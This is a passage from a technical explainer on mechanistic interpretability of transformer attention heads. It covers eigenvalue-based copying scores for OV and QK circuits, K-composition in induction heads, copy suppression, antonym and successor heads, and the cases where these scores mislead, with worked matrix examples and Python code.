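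*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) suggests why copy suppression in Pythia models lowers the wrong name's logit in the naming task rather than the right one's. By the time the suppression heads act, the model strongly predicts both names, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

In Llama-2 models, McDougall and colleagues found no clear division between heads that support the correct name and heads that oppose it. They conclude that these models perform the naming task differently.

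### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories and regard all of them as speculative.

The first is that suppression heads reduce overconfidence, which is similar to Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging. Once a prediction is almost certain, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss, even if the prediction is right. L10H7 stood out for reducing a measure of overconfidence that compares the model's probabilities with how often it is right. According to the paper, removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. The measurement implies the reverse, so the two words are probably swapped.

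*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives this theory some support. It describes toy models in which a suppressing head works in parallel with a copying head and attends to the same tokens. Because the suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output, it can't be detecting and correcting that head's mistakes. It seems instead to make small adjustments to the copying head's effect.

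The second theory is that these heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text once they have already appeared, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, leaving errors for later heads to correct. The order of events in training fits this theory. Besides the Pythia results, *Copying Before Suppression* reports a similar order in two Stanford GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, the model's handling of the repeated name already hurt performance, but ablating the head that would later suppress the name had almost no effect. By the end of training, ablating the suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other.

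*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that name movers and suppression heads emerge on the same timescale in Pythia, with the name movers appearing after 2 to 8 billion training tokens. The delay that *Copying Before Suppression* measured in the 160-million-parameter model fits within that range, although the two findings seem to disagree. Pythia models process about 2 billion tokens per 1,000 steps, and suppression took hold in that model between steps 2,000 and 3,000, or after about 4 to 6 billion tokens.

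The order alone doesn't establish the cause. *Copying Before Suppression* points out that suppression may become useful only once copying exists, or that the training data may produce the order. Telling these explanations apart would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression. The order is also compatible with the first theory, because a model that hasn't learned to copy has no overconfident copying to reduce.

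The third theory, that suppression heads offset the tendency of tied embeddings to repeat the current token, can't explain the suppression heads in models with untied embeddings, such as Pythia.

The function words that L10H7 fails to suppress don't help to decide between the theories, because all three predict this exception. McDougall and colleagues note that these words have shorter unembedding vectors than average, so the model may predict them less confidently, and tied embeddings do little to make them repeat. Seeing "of" once is also weak evidence about whether it will appear again, so there is no reason to copy it naively.

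### What the eigenvalues alone would have shown

An analyst who computed only the spectrum of L10H7's full OV matrix would almost certainly have found a negative score and marked L10H7 as a possible suppression head. The eigenvectors with the largest negative eigenvalues might also have shown that the head suppresses related word forms together. The score would not have shown the exceptions for function words, which are too few to affect a sum over the whole vocabulary.

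The spectrum also would not have distinguished L10H7 from a head with the same OV circuit but L3H0's attention. Such a head would discourage the model from repeating the current token. Only the QK circuit and the experiments on real text connect L10H7's negative OV circuit to the model's predictions.

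## Testing QK circuits for token matching and prefix matching

The eigenvalue calculation works on QK circuits too, where positive eigenvalues suggest that a head attends to matching tokens.

### Attention to the same token

In the first layer, queries and keys both come directly from token embeddings. Leaving position aside, the attention scores between all pairs of tokens form the full QK matrix:

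W_E^T W_QK W_E

Each row corresponds to a query token (the current one) and each column to a key token (one the head could attend to). A diagonal entry is the score that a token gives to another copy of itself, and the eigenvalues add up to the sum of these entries. Olsson and colleagues call a matrix with positive eigenvalues "same-matching" because it favours keys that resemble the query.

The computation is nearly the same as for OV circuits, but the factors are now W_E^T W_Q^T and W_K W_E. Their reversed product is again 64 by 64. For later heads, the effective embedding is usually a better input than W_E, though for L10H7 the query side needs the unembedding instead.

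Centring works differently for QK circuits because softmax compares the keys available to one query, so adding the same amount to every score in a row has no effect on attention. Suppose two tokens each score 5 with themselves and 6 with each other. The eigenvalues are 11 and −1, and the copying-score formula gives 0.83, even though each token attends more to the other than to itself. Subtracting each row's mean leaves −0.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, which changes the eigenvalues to 0 and −1 and the score to −1. An analyst should therefore subtract the average embedding from every column of W_E on the key side before computing a QK spectrum.

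This doesn't make different rows comparable. Elhage and colleagues note that there is no clearly right way to normalise QK weights across queries. A query token with a long embedding has large entries in its row and so counts more in the trace. The diagonal rank test avoids this problem if the analyst ranks each diagonal entry within its row, because adding a constant to a row or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the order.

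The full QK matrix also leaves out position. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each token embedding, so the score splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The matrix covers only the first. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys so that the score depends on the distance between them, giving a different matrix for each distance. O'Desky uses the matrix for distance zero when comparing such models with others. A head that matches tokens at distance zero may not do so 500 tokens back, so it is worth computing the spectrum at several distances.

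### Deriving the K-composition term

An induction head has to compare the current token with the token before the one it attends to. The embedding at the attended position doesn't contain that earlier token, so another head must first move it there.

Take a two-layer model without MLPs, and let p be a first-layer head that always attends to the previous position. Ignoring the other first-layer heads, the derivation has four steps:

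1. At source position j, head p adds W_OV^p W_E t_(j−1) to the stream. The second layer therefore reads x_j = W_E t_j + W_OV^p W_E t_(j−1).
2. At destination position i, it similarly reads x_i = W_E t_i + W_OV^p W_E t_(i−1).
3. A second-layer head computes the score x_i^T W_QK x_j. Each vector is a sum of two parts, so multiplying out gives four terms.
4. The term that combines the first part of x_i with the second part of x_j is t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV^p W_E) t_(j−1).

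| Query token | Key token | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| current, t_i | attended, t_j | W_E^T W_QK W_E |
| current, t_i | before the attended one, t_(j−1) | W_E^T W_QK W_OV^p W_E |
| before the current one, t_(i−1) | attended, t_j | W_E^T (W_OV^p)^T W_QK W_E |
| before the current one, t_(i−1) | before the attended one, t_(j−1) | W_E^T (W_OV^p)^T W_QK W_OV^p W_E |

The second row is the K-composition term. If "James Bond" appeared earlier and the current token is "James", the score for attending to "Bond" includes this matrix's diagonal entry for "James". A matrix with a strongly positive diagonal therefore produces prefix matching for any token, and its eigenvalues have a positive sum.

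A real model has many more terms. With 12 heads in the first layer, each side of the score has 13 parts (the embedding and 12 head outputs), so each second-layer head has 169 terms.

The two heads' matrices have to be tested as a product, because neither needs to have positive eigenvalues by itself. Suppose the embeddings of three tokens lie along dimensions 1 to 3 of the residual stream. The previous-token head copies each token's value into dimensions 4 to 6, and the induction head compares dimensions 1 to 3 of the query with dimensions 4 to 6 of the key. W_OV^p and W_QK both have only zero eigenvalues, since each connects one set of dimensions to a separate set. But the K-composition term is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1.

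Trained models can work in much the same way. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes two-layer attention-only models that do so in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In these models, the previous-token head copies tokens into a new subspace and the induction head's QK matrix maps them back. Redwood also replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact prefix matches recovered about 65%.

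Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. If "A B C" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "A B", this kind of match compares the two A's as well as the two B's when the head attends to C. Its matrix includes an earlier head on both the query and key sides, so the K-composition term in the table doesn't capture it.

### QK and OV scores together

Elhage and colleagues applied the test to a two-layer attention-only model. Several second-layer heads appeared to perform induction, and all of them drew on one first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token. The group plotted how positive each head's QK eigenvalues were against how positive its OV eigenvalues were. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive.

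This is what the proposed mechanism requires. An anti-induction head would instead combine positive QK eigenvalues with negative OV eigenvalues.

Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads because of their unusually strong K-composition, and part of the test examines the same K-composition term, so the result could seem circular. They reply that a large term need not be positive, and that the selection did not require the OV circuits to be positive either.

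The reply holds up for the signs. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured K-composition with a norm, and reversing the sign of a matrix leaves its norm unchanged. The bug in the paper's composition diagram doesn't change this, because the quantity the software computed by mistake was also a norm. But the researchers had already seen the heads attend to the expected positions in a passage of *Harry Potter* and in a random sequence repeated three times, so the plot is better evidence about how known induction heads work than about how reliably the scores would find unknown ones.

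### A trace measure for many earlier heads

In a deeper model, an induction head could take its keys from any of several previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues combine them into one measure in four steps:

1. For each head in an earlier layer, average the attention it gives to the previous token over an example text.
2. Compute the K-composition matrix W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E for the later head with each earlier head.
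3. Add up these matrices, weighting each one by the average from step 1.
4. Take the trace of the sum.

The trace of a weighted sum of matrices is the weighted sum of their traces, so a program can compute it without building the combined matrix. This shortcut doesn't work for a score that divides by the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

To check the measure, Olsson and colleagues compared it with the heads' behavior on 25 random tokens repeated four times. For each head, they averaged the attention from a token to the positions where an induction head should attend. In small attention-only models, this prefix matching score correlated well with the trace.

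Unlike the copying score, the trace depends on the size of the weights. When Olsson and colleagues plotted it over training, the curves bent at about 5 billion tokens, where they had changed the weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights). They regard the bend as unrelated to the formation of induction heads, which happened earlier. A normalised score is therefore safer for comparing checkpoints, while the trace is useful for finding the strongest heads in one model.

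Step 1 requires running the model, although a previous-token head can sometimes be identified from the weights. With sinusoidal position embeddings, moving one position along the text is a rotation, so a QK circuit can select a fixed distance by rotating the position vectors. The angles of its complex eigenvalues then give the distance, provided we know how far one position rotates each pair of dimensions. When Kundu withheld the position embeddings of a small model trained on Python code, Claude could recover only relative distances. It guessed which first-layer head attended one position back, choosing L0H3 in three runs but L0H4 and L0H5 in the other two. It found the copying head L3H1 in all five runs but never named L2H0, which was a previous-token head according to the measurements.

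The code below continues the earlier sketches. `match_spectra` returns a head's normalised score and a second set of eigenvalues, which are explained below in the discussion of bilinear forms. `prefix_trace` computes the four-step measure, with the keys centred as described above.

```python
W_Q, W_K = model.W_Q.double(), model.W_K.double()
centred = W_E - W_E.mean(0)           # only differences between keys matter

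def qk_factors(l, h, prev=None):
    keys = centred
    if prev is not None:              # K-composition with an earlier head
        pl, ph = prev
        keys = keys @ W_V[pl, ph // group] @ W_O[pl, ph]
    return W_E @ W_Q[l, h], keys @ W_K[l, h // group]

def match_spectra(l, h, prev=None):
    q, k = qk_factors(l, h, prev)     # full matrix is q @ k.T
    sym = torch.cat([k, q], 1).T @ torch.cat([q, k], 1) / 2
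    return copying_score(k.T @ q), torch.linalg.eigvals(sym).real

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)   # any ordinary passage

def prefix_trace(l, h):
    total = 0.0
    for pl in range(l):
        for ph in range(model.cfg.n_heads):
            weight = cache["pattern", pl][0, ph].diagonal(-1).mean().item()
            q, k = qk_factors(l, h, (pl, ph))
            total += weight * (q * k).sum().item()
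    return total
```

### Induction that the K-composition term misses

A low trace does not rule out an induction head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic because it treats positions like addresses:

1. An earlier head attends from the current token to a previous copy of it, at position k.
2. The earlier head's OV circuit copies the position embedding of k into the current token's residual stream.
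3. The induction head reads this position in its query and rotates it forward by one, so the query matches the key at position k + 1.

This is Q-composition, because the earlier head contributes to the query. In "James Bond … James", the earlier head copies the position of the first "James" to the second, and the induction head attends to the next position, where "Bond" is. The key only has to encode its own position, so no previous-token head is involved, and the four-step measure gives little weight to the earlier head.

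If W_P is the matrix of position embeddings and d is the earlier head, the relevant term is

W_P^T (W_OV^d)^T W_QK W_P

This matrix has a row and a column for each position. For induction, its largest entries should lie one place to the right of the diagonal, where the key position is k + 1. The trace is the wrong summary because it adds up only the diagonal entries. A more direct check is to average the entries at each offset and see whether the average is highest at +1. The earlier head d attends to copies of its own token, so the same-matching test can help find it.

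Pointer arithmetic requires position information in the residual stream. The models that Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues trained add position only when computing queries and keys, so they couldn't use this mechanism. Rotary embeddings also keep position out of the stream, so the trace may be a better guide in a rotary model than in GPT-2.

Other models can use earlier heads on both sides of the score. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using context from both sides. At a masked position, the model can't use the current token as its query because it has to predict that token. Instead, a first-layer head brings in a neighbouring token, and the same head supplies the matching neighbour at the source position. For matches on the preceding token, this is the last row of the table of four terms. Testing only the second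 row would miss the main part of the match.

### Why the symmetric part matters

An OV circuit maps one vector to another, so the equation M v = λ v compares an input with an output. A QK circuit is a bilinear form, which takes two vectors and returns a single number, x^T M y. Whether a vector x matches itself depends on the sign of x^T M x, and the eigenvalues of M don't always determine that sign.

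For example, let M have rows (1, −4) and (0, 1). Both of its eigenvalues are 1, so its score is also 1. But for x = (1, 1),

x^T M x = 1 − 4 + 0 + 1 = −2

Each of the two tokens matches itself, but an equal mixture of them gets a negative score with itself. Mixtures are normal in the residual stream, where one vector holds many properties of a token along with information from elsewhere in the text.

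To see where the sign comes from, split M into a symmetric part S = (M + M^T)/2 and an antisymmetric part T = (M − M^T)/2. Transposing the number x^T T x can't change it, but it also reverses its sign because T^T = −T. The number must therefore be zero, which leaves

x^T M x = x^T S x = Σ_k μ_k (p_k · x)²

Here μ_k are the eigenvalues of S, which are always real, and p_k are its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular and have length 1. A negative μ_k lowers the self-score of any vector with a component along p_k. In the example, S has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1), with eigenvalues 3 and −1. The vector (1, 1) lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1.

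The eigenvalues of S are therefore useful alongside those of M, including for the K-composition term, which also compares two tokens. The last line of `match_spectra` returns the eigenvalues of S that can be nonzero. It computes them from a 128 by 128 matrix, because S has rank at most 128 for a head with 64 dimensions.

S normally has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues whatever the head has learned, so only their sizes are informative. O'Desky sorts the positive and negative eigenvalues by size, pairs them off, and adds up the squared amounts by which one side exceeds the other. For W_QK in GPT-2 small, the positive side is stronger in 36.8% of heads, the negative side is stronger in 29.2%, and the remaining 34.0% are close to balanced. Over all fourteen models in the survey, the figures are 57.4%, 14.1% and 28.5%. The calculation uses W_QK without any embedding, so these percentages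 don't measure how many heads attend to matching tokens.

The symmetric part also leaves out the direction of attention. The antisymmetric part contributes x^T T y to the score when x attends to y and −x^T T y when y attends to x, so it can make "Obama" attend to "Barack" more strongly than "Barack" attends to "Obama". This matters more in models that predict the next token than in models that see text on both sides. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compared the two types across many model families and found W_QK less symmetric in the next-token models. Even so, O'Desky found that in each of the fourteen models, all next-token predictors, between 76% and 99% of heads were more symmetric than random ones.

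### L1H5, a head that avoids its own token

L1H5 in GPT-2 small attends to tokens related to the current token, but not to the current token itself or other copies of it. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" to "green" and "blue". If the text has no related token, L1H5 attends to the start-of-text token. On lists of shuffled colours, animals, numbers and other categories, it fits this pattern far better than any other head in the model.

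The head's attention depends almost entirely on token identity. Replacing the position embeddings or the first attention layer's output with averages made almost no difference, while the token embedding and the first MLP's output both mattered. The sum of those two is therefore a good input for the full QK matrix. In this matrix, the top 10 keys for "red" include "Green", "blue" and "Yellow" but no form of "red". The symmetric part of W_QK alone reproduces this pattern.

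The formula for x^T S x suggests how this can happen. Suppose S has an eigenvalue of 2 for a direction that distinguishes animals from vehicles, and −1 for a direction that distinguishes the members of each category. Let "cat" be (1, 1), "dog" (1, −1), "car" (−1, 1) and "van" (−1, −1). The scores with "cat" as the query are:

| Key | Category part | Identity part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | −1 | 1 |
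| dog | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| car | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| van | −2 | 1 | −1 |

"Cat" scores higher with "dog" than with itself, and every other token likewise scores higher with its partner, because the negative eigenvalue lowers the score when the query and key agree on identity. Yet the nonzero eigenvalues of the four-by-four score matrix are 8 and −4, which gives a normalised score of +0.33. Ranking heads by this normalised score could therefore miss L1H5, just as ranking them by OV score could miss a head that suppresses only within a category. The rank test would detect L1H5, since no token ranks first in its own row.

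An editing test supports this account of L1H5. All the negative eigenvalues of S were multiplied by a factor α of 1.1, 0 or −0.5, and the scores between tokens were recalculated from the rebuilt matrix. As α fell, the diagonal became stronger, so tokens attended more to themselves, while related tokens still scored highly. The invented example behaves similarly. As α falls from 1.1 to 0 to −0.5, the score of "cat" with itself rises from 0.9 to 2 to 2.5, and its score with "dog" falls from 3.1 to 2 to 1.5.

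Part of this result was inevitable, because reducing α shrinks or reverses negative terms and so can only raise x^T S x, for any vector in any head. The informative finding is that the diagonal rose relative to the scores of related tokens while the categories stayed intact. The test changed only a matrix of calculated scores, so it doesn't show how the edit would affect the model's predictions. Editing the negative eigenvalues of several other heads in the same way would be a useful control.

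L1H5 has the usual 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, so its unusual behavior must come from how large the negative ones are and how token vectors line up with their directions. An early count found that 33 of 64 were negative, but O'Desky points out that it covered only the 64 largest by absolute value.

### Learning features for queries and keys

Eigenvectors are a limited way to describe attention, because each one uses the same combination of tokens for the query and the key. Many useful rules pair different things, such as a verb with its subject. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team tried to learn such pairs directly, using a method they call QK diagonalization (*Progress on Attention*). One encoder turns a head's queries into a list of features, and a separate encoder does the same for its keys. Each query feature interacts only with the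 key feature in the same place on the other list. Adding up these interactions and applying softmax should reproduce the head's attention pattern.

In the simplest version, each interaction is the product of two numbers, so it has rank 1. A head with 64 dimensions already computes its score as a sum of 64 such products, one for each dimension of the query and key. The learned features simplify this only if far fewer than 64 are active at a time. Jermyn and colleagues found this hard to achieve while closely matching the original attention patterns.

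In almost every variant Jermyn and colleagues tried, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many features they allowed. Some were more specific than token matching, such as one that performed induction on surnames and another that did so on syllables in words starting with C or K. A positive K-composition score would combine all of these into one number. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of rank-1 features can't represent attention, and they moved on to higher-rank features. They describe the results as preliminary.

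Another of their experiments raises doubts about testing heads one at a time. They trained a model to approximate an attention layer's output, and each feature in the model could use the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A head with an ambiguous QK spectrum may therefore contribute part of a pattern that can only be understood together with other heads.

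Later work puts more emphasis on the inputs a model actually receives. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add them to attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces a particular output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space of queries and keys into a few low-rank parts. In large language models, it finds parts that match semantic categories and others that match binding features, which mark the items in a text that belong together. An eigenvalue test with token embeddings can't detect a match on binding, because the same token can belong with different items in different texts.

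## Where the eigenvalue score misleads

The copying score can be 1 for a head that doesn't copy and near zero for a head that copies perfectly. A little extra computation on the same weights reveals most of these errors.

### Positive eigenvalues without copying

For a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV matrix with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so its copying score is 1. But attending to token 1 lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the logit of token 2 by 2.

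This happens because the eigenvectors, (2, −1) and (1, −1), are only 18 degrees apart. Token 1 by itself is the vector (1, 0), which equals (2, −1) minus (1, −1). The matrix leaves (2, −1) unchanged and triples (1, −1), so the output is

(2, −1) − 3 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2)

The matrix preserves the direction of both eigenvectors but not of their difference. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, like those of a symmetric matrix, and scaled to length 1, a token t's effect on its own logit would be Σ_k λ_k v_k[t]², which can't be negative if every eigenvalue is positive. For other matrices, the left eigenvector's entry u_k[t] replaces one factor of v_k[t], and the product u_k[t] v_k[t] can be negative.

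The matrix with rows (8, 4, 4), (−4, −2, −2) and (−4, −2, −2) is a more extreme case. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 4, so it also scores 1, but the head raises the logit of token 1 and lowers the other two whichever token it attends to. In a larger vocabulary, a head can score 1 even if attending to any token but one lowers that token's own logit.

The average of the three columns, about (5.3, −2.7, −2.7), is a constant push toward token 1. Because W_U is centered, a constant push does not affect the nonzero eigenvalues, just as a value bias does not. They describe only how the head's effect varies with the attended token. Subtracting the average column leaves 2.7, 0.7 and 0.7 on the diagonal, so each token favors itself relative to the constant push. Since the eigenvalues do not reflect that push, an analyst should compute the average column and list the tokens it raises most.

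Subtracting the average column doesn't remove every counterexample. The matrix with rows (−1, −4, 5), (2, 5, −7) and (−1, −1, 2) has an average column of zero and eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0, but token 1 still lowers its own logit. Only the diagonal shows this, so it helps to count the negative entries there.

Because of counterexamples like these, Elhage and colleagues didn't treat the score as proof in 2021. They defended it by arguing that a matrix with positive eigenvalues still copies "on average" and that such eigenvalues are unlikely by default. The second argument is strong when many eigenvalues of similar size are all positive, but weak when one eigenvalue dominates, since half of all random rank-1 matrices score exactly 1.

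One large eigenvalue can also hide the rest of the spectrum. A head with one eigenvalue of 300 and 63 eigenvalues of −1 scores 0.65, but without the largest eigenvalue it would score −1. A useful number to report beside the score is the effective number of eigenvalues:

(Σ_i |λ_i|)² / Σ_i |λ_i|²

This number is 64 if all 64 eigenvalues are equally large, and about 1.5 for the head above. If it is small, the analyst should examine the leading eigenvectors and recompute the score without them.

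### Heads that copy gender, number or tense

Suppose attending to "he", "him", "she" or "her" adds 1 to the logits of both words of the same gender and subtracts 1 from the logits of the other two. The only nonzero eigenvalue is 4, so the head scores 1. But "he" and "him" have identical columns, so the head copies only the gender of the attended word, not the word itself. The heads that Elhage and colleagues saw carrying gender, number and tense in slightly larger models could have spectra like this.

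A high score therefore doesn't show that a head repeats words. The diagonal rank test can distinguish a head that copies words from one that copies only a property of them, such as grammatical number. If a head carried only grammatical number, and the vocabulary were half singular and half plural, each token's own logit would tie with the logits of half the vocabulary. The effective number of eigenvalues would also be close to 1, because a two-way distinction needs only one direction.

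### Antonym and successor heads

Some heads have a precise and useful OV circuit that maps each token to a different one. For example, a head might act on a vocabulary made up of pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", where attending to a word changes its own logit by a and its partner's by b. Each pair has the eigenvalues a + b, for the two words together, and a − b, for the difference between them. Centring removes only one eigenvalue from the whole vocabulary, so it has little effect when there are many pairs.

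| Head | Own logit (a) | Partner's logit (b) | Eigenvalues per pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the word | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Copies the pair's topic | 1 | 1 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Swaps opposites | 0 | 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Swaps opposites and suppresses the word | −1 | 3 | 2, −4 | −0.33 |

A test with 54 pairs of opposites found apparent antonym heads in 11 of 13 real models, which ranged from 70 million to 3 billion parameters. The test restricted each head's OV matrix to the 108 words, using their representations after the first MLP, and counted how many words raised their opposite's logit more than any other word's. The best head in Pythia-1B did so for a little over 60% of the words. Some of its errors were near misses, such as mapping "loud" to "soft" instead of "quiet". In the two smallest Pythia models, the top heads raised the logits of a word and its opposite alike.

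The antonym heads had similar spectra across models, and their largest eigenvalues almost always had negative real parts and imaginary parts near zero. In the table, a − b is larger in magnitude than a + b exactly when a and b have opposite signs, so this spectral pattern would make sense if the heads also lowered the attended word's own logit. L15H3 in Pythia-2.8B visibly does this. The match is only suggestive, because a head's spectrum covers everything it does, not just these 54 pairs. An attempt to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions was also inconclusive.

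A search for suppression heads can turn up antonym heads. Sorting one column of a head's OV matrix is enough to tell the two types apart, because an antonym head also strongly raises the logit of one particular word.

Ablations partly supported the weight-based ranking of antonym heads. The test measured each model's loss on the second word of each pair in a list of opposites, with one pair per line. In two of the four models tested, removing the top-ranked antonym head increased this loss more than removing any other head. Other heads that recognise the pattern of the list also help with this task, so a mismatch isn't strong evidence against the ranking.

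Longer cycles also score near zero. If attending to each weekday raises only the logit of the next day, the seven eigenvalues are the seventh roots of 1. They lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and add up to zero. Plotting the eigenvalues in the complex plane would show this ring, which isn't visible from the score alone.

Sequences that don't loop are harder to recognise. If "1" raises "2", "2" raises "3" and so on up to "20", which raises nothing, then every eigenvalue is zero. Adding an effect of 0.000001 from "20" back to "1" produces a ring of 20 eigenvalues with a radius of 0.5. The spectrum of such a head may therefore depend mostly on stray entries, even though the main pattern is obvious in the matrix.

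Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a better test for these successor heads, which map an item to the next one in a sequence. The researchers took numbers, letters, days and months, and used each token's vector after the first MLP as input to every head in an 18-layer model. For each head, they counted how often the token it promoted most within this set was the next item. The top head did this for about 80% of the tokens, and the second for about 60%. The top head also promoted matching items from other lists, so for "1" it promoted "two", "second" and "February" as well as "2". It almost always suppressed earlier items in the same list. The three best heads by a related weights-based measure ranked first, third and fifth when the researchers ablated every head on real sequences.

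The same approach works for any relation that can be written as pairs of tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored heads in six models on 20 relations, including copying, country to capital and English to French. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the k logits that the first token raises most. Reversing the sign of the matrix gives a score for suppressing the second token. In Pythia 12B, removing the top heads for country to capital cut accuracy on that task from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. The method finds only relations that someone has listed, so heads with large outputs and scores near zero are good candidates to examine for other relations.

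### Copies that the unembedding does not read

A previous-token head copies information without necessarily raising any token's logit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains the difference using features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent properties. A copying head maps a feature X, such as "this token is James", to say(X), which makes the model output "James". A previous-token head maps X to prev(X), "the previous token was James". Embeddings roughly represent X in very early layers, and unembeddings roughly represent say(X) in very late ones. The full OV matrix connects embeddings to unembeddings, so it captures the mapping from X to say(X) but not the one from X to prev(X).

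If the prev(X) directions were exactly perpendicular to the rows of W_U, the full OV matrix would be zero and the score would be 0/0. In a real model they overlap slightly. Because the score doesn't depend on the matrix's scale, this small overlap can entirely determine the score, and the result can look normal.

The residual stream has room for many such directions. Elhage and colleagues found that, in models with a large residual stream, the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions and shared only some of them.

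L4H11 in GPT-2 small affects the model's predictions through the induction heads that read its output, a route that the full OV matrix leaves out. The head gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. In one prompt, "turtle" had followed "ninja", and the model predicted "turtle" after a later "ninja" with 99% probability. An intervention redirected L4H11's attention so that the head marked "pirate" as the word after "ninja", and also doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

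Some heads write mostly in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. To find them, an analyst can divide the norm of W_U W_OV W_E by the norm of W_OV W_E for each head and look for ratios that are unusually low for the model. The analyst can then replace W_U with the matrices of later heads, as in the K-composition term.

This problem is likely to be most common in early layers. Elhelo and Geva found most of their relation heads in the middle and upper layers. They also used GPT-4o to describe what heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B do, based on the strongest effects in their OV matrices. GPT-4o identified a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

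Later heads can also reverse the sign of an effect. If one head writes the negative of what it reads, and a second head reads that output and writes its negative, the pair copies. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its OV circuit is W_OV² W_OV¹, where the superscripts number the heads. In their two-layer model, removing all such paths had little effect, but they suspect that the paths matter more in larger models, which have many more possible pairs.

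A negative score may also come from a head that clears space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_OV that attended mainly to the current token, and they suggest that these heads delete information that is no longer needed. In the full OV matrix, such a head could look like one meant to stop the current token from repeating.

### Inputs that no longer resemble tokens

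W_E has the opposite weakness to W_U, because it describes what early heads read better than what late heads read. The effective embedding only partly corrects this, because in deeper layers the information at a position may have little to do with the token there.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The token embedding of "a" doesn't include the Zambia features, so a matrix built from token embeddings could not be used to predict the attention or what a head would copy from that position.

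Heads that copy whole words depend on information that earlier layers have stored. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* calls them concept induction heads. If "windowpane" consists of the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", and the model is about to repeat the word, an ordinary induction head attends to "window", while a concept induction head attends to "ane", where earlier layers have gathered the meaning of the whole word. W_E has no column for "windowpane", so a copying score built from it measures only what the head would do with "ane" by itself.

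The researchers found concept heads by moving each head's output from a prompt containing a repeated word into one without it, then measuring how much this raised the probability of the word's second token. In all four models, this score did not correlate with a similar score for token heads, which measures copying of single random tokens. Removing the top concept heads from Llama-2-7b made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing the top token heads stopped it from copying nonsense and had little effect on the other tasks. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been told to copy. A search for high eigenvalue scores could therefore find the heads that copy text exactly and miss those that copy meaning.

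Token-based measures don't always fail in deeper layers, though. Luger and colleagues describe an induction head for poetry that matches line endings by sound, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The matching is loose, but the head's OV circuit copies the line break, as in an ordinary induction head. Elhelo and Geva tested whether scores from single tokens predicted what heads did with names and words made of several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the scores correlated with the heads' actual outputs at least about as well as they did for single tokens.

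### Heads that attend elsewhere or do several jobs

A copying OV circuit has little effect if the head rarely attends to the tokens it would copy. Anthropic's 2024 update warns of the same problem with successor heads, and adds that a head's output may be too small to matter or its indirect effects may outweigh its direct ones. Two heads in layers 3 and 5 had low successor scores but ranked second and fourth in the ablations. The researchers suggest that these heads pass information to later successor heads or MLPs.

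*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) shows how much it can matter where a head attends. Models had to answer a question using one relevant passage in a long text. Some heads strongly raised the logit of the correct answer, but mostly while attending to other parts of the text. Removing these heads did no more damage than removing random ones. On most of the models, a score combining a head's effect on the answer with where it attended identified important heads better than a score based on attention alone.

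A single score can also average over unrelated behaviors. If a head copies one group of tokens and suppresses another equally strongly, the positive and negative eigenvalues cancel and the score is zero. Luger and colleagues studied an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 already known for tracking the width of a line of text. It also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Elhelo and Geva found that 38% of the heads they classified in GPT-2 XL implemented relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. The remedy is to compute the diagonal separately for names, numbers, punctuation and other token groups.

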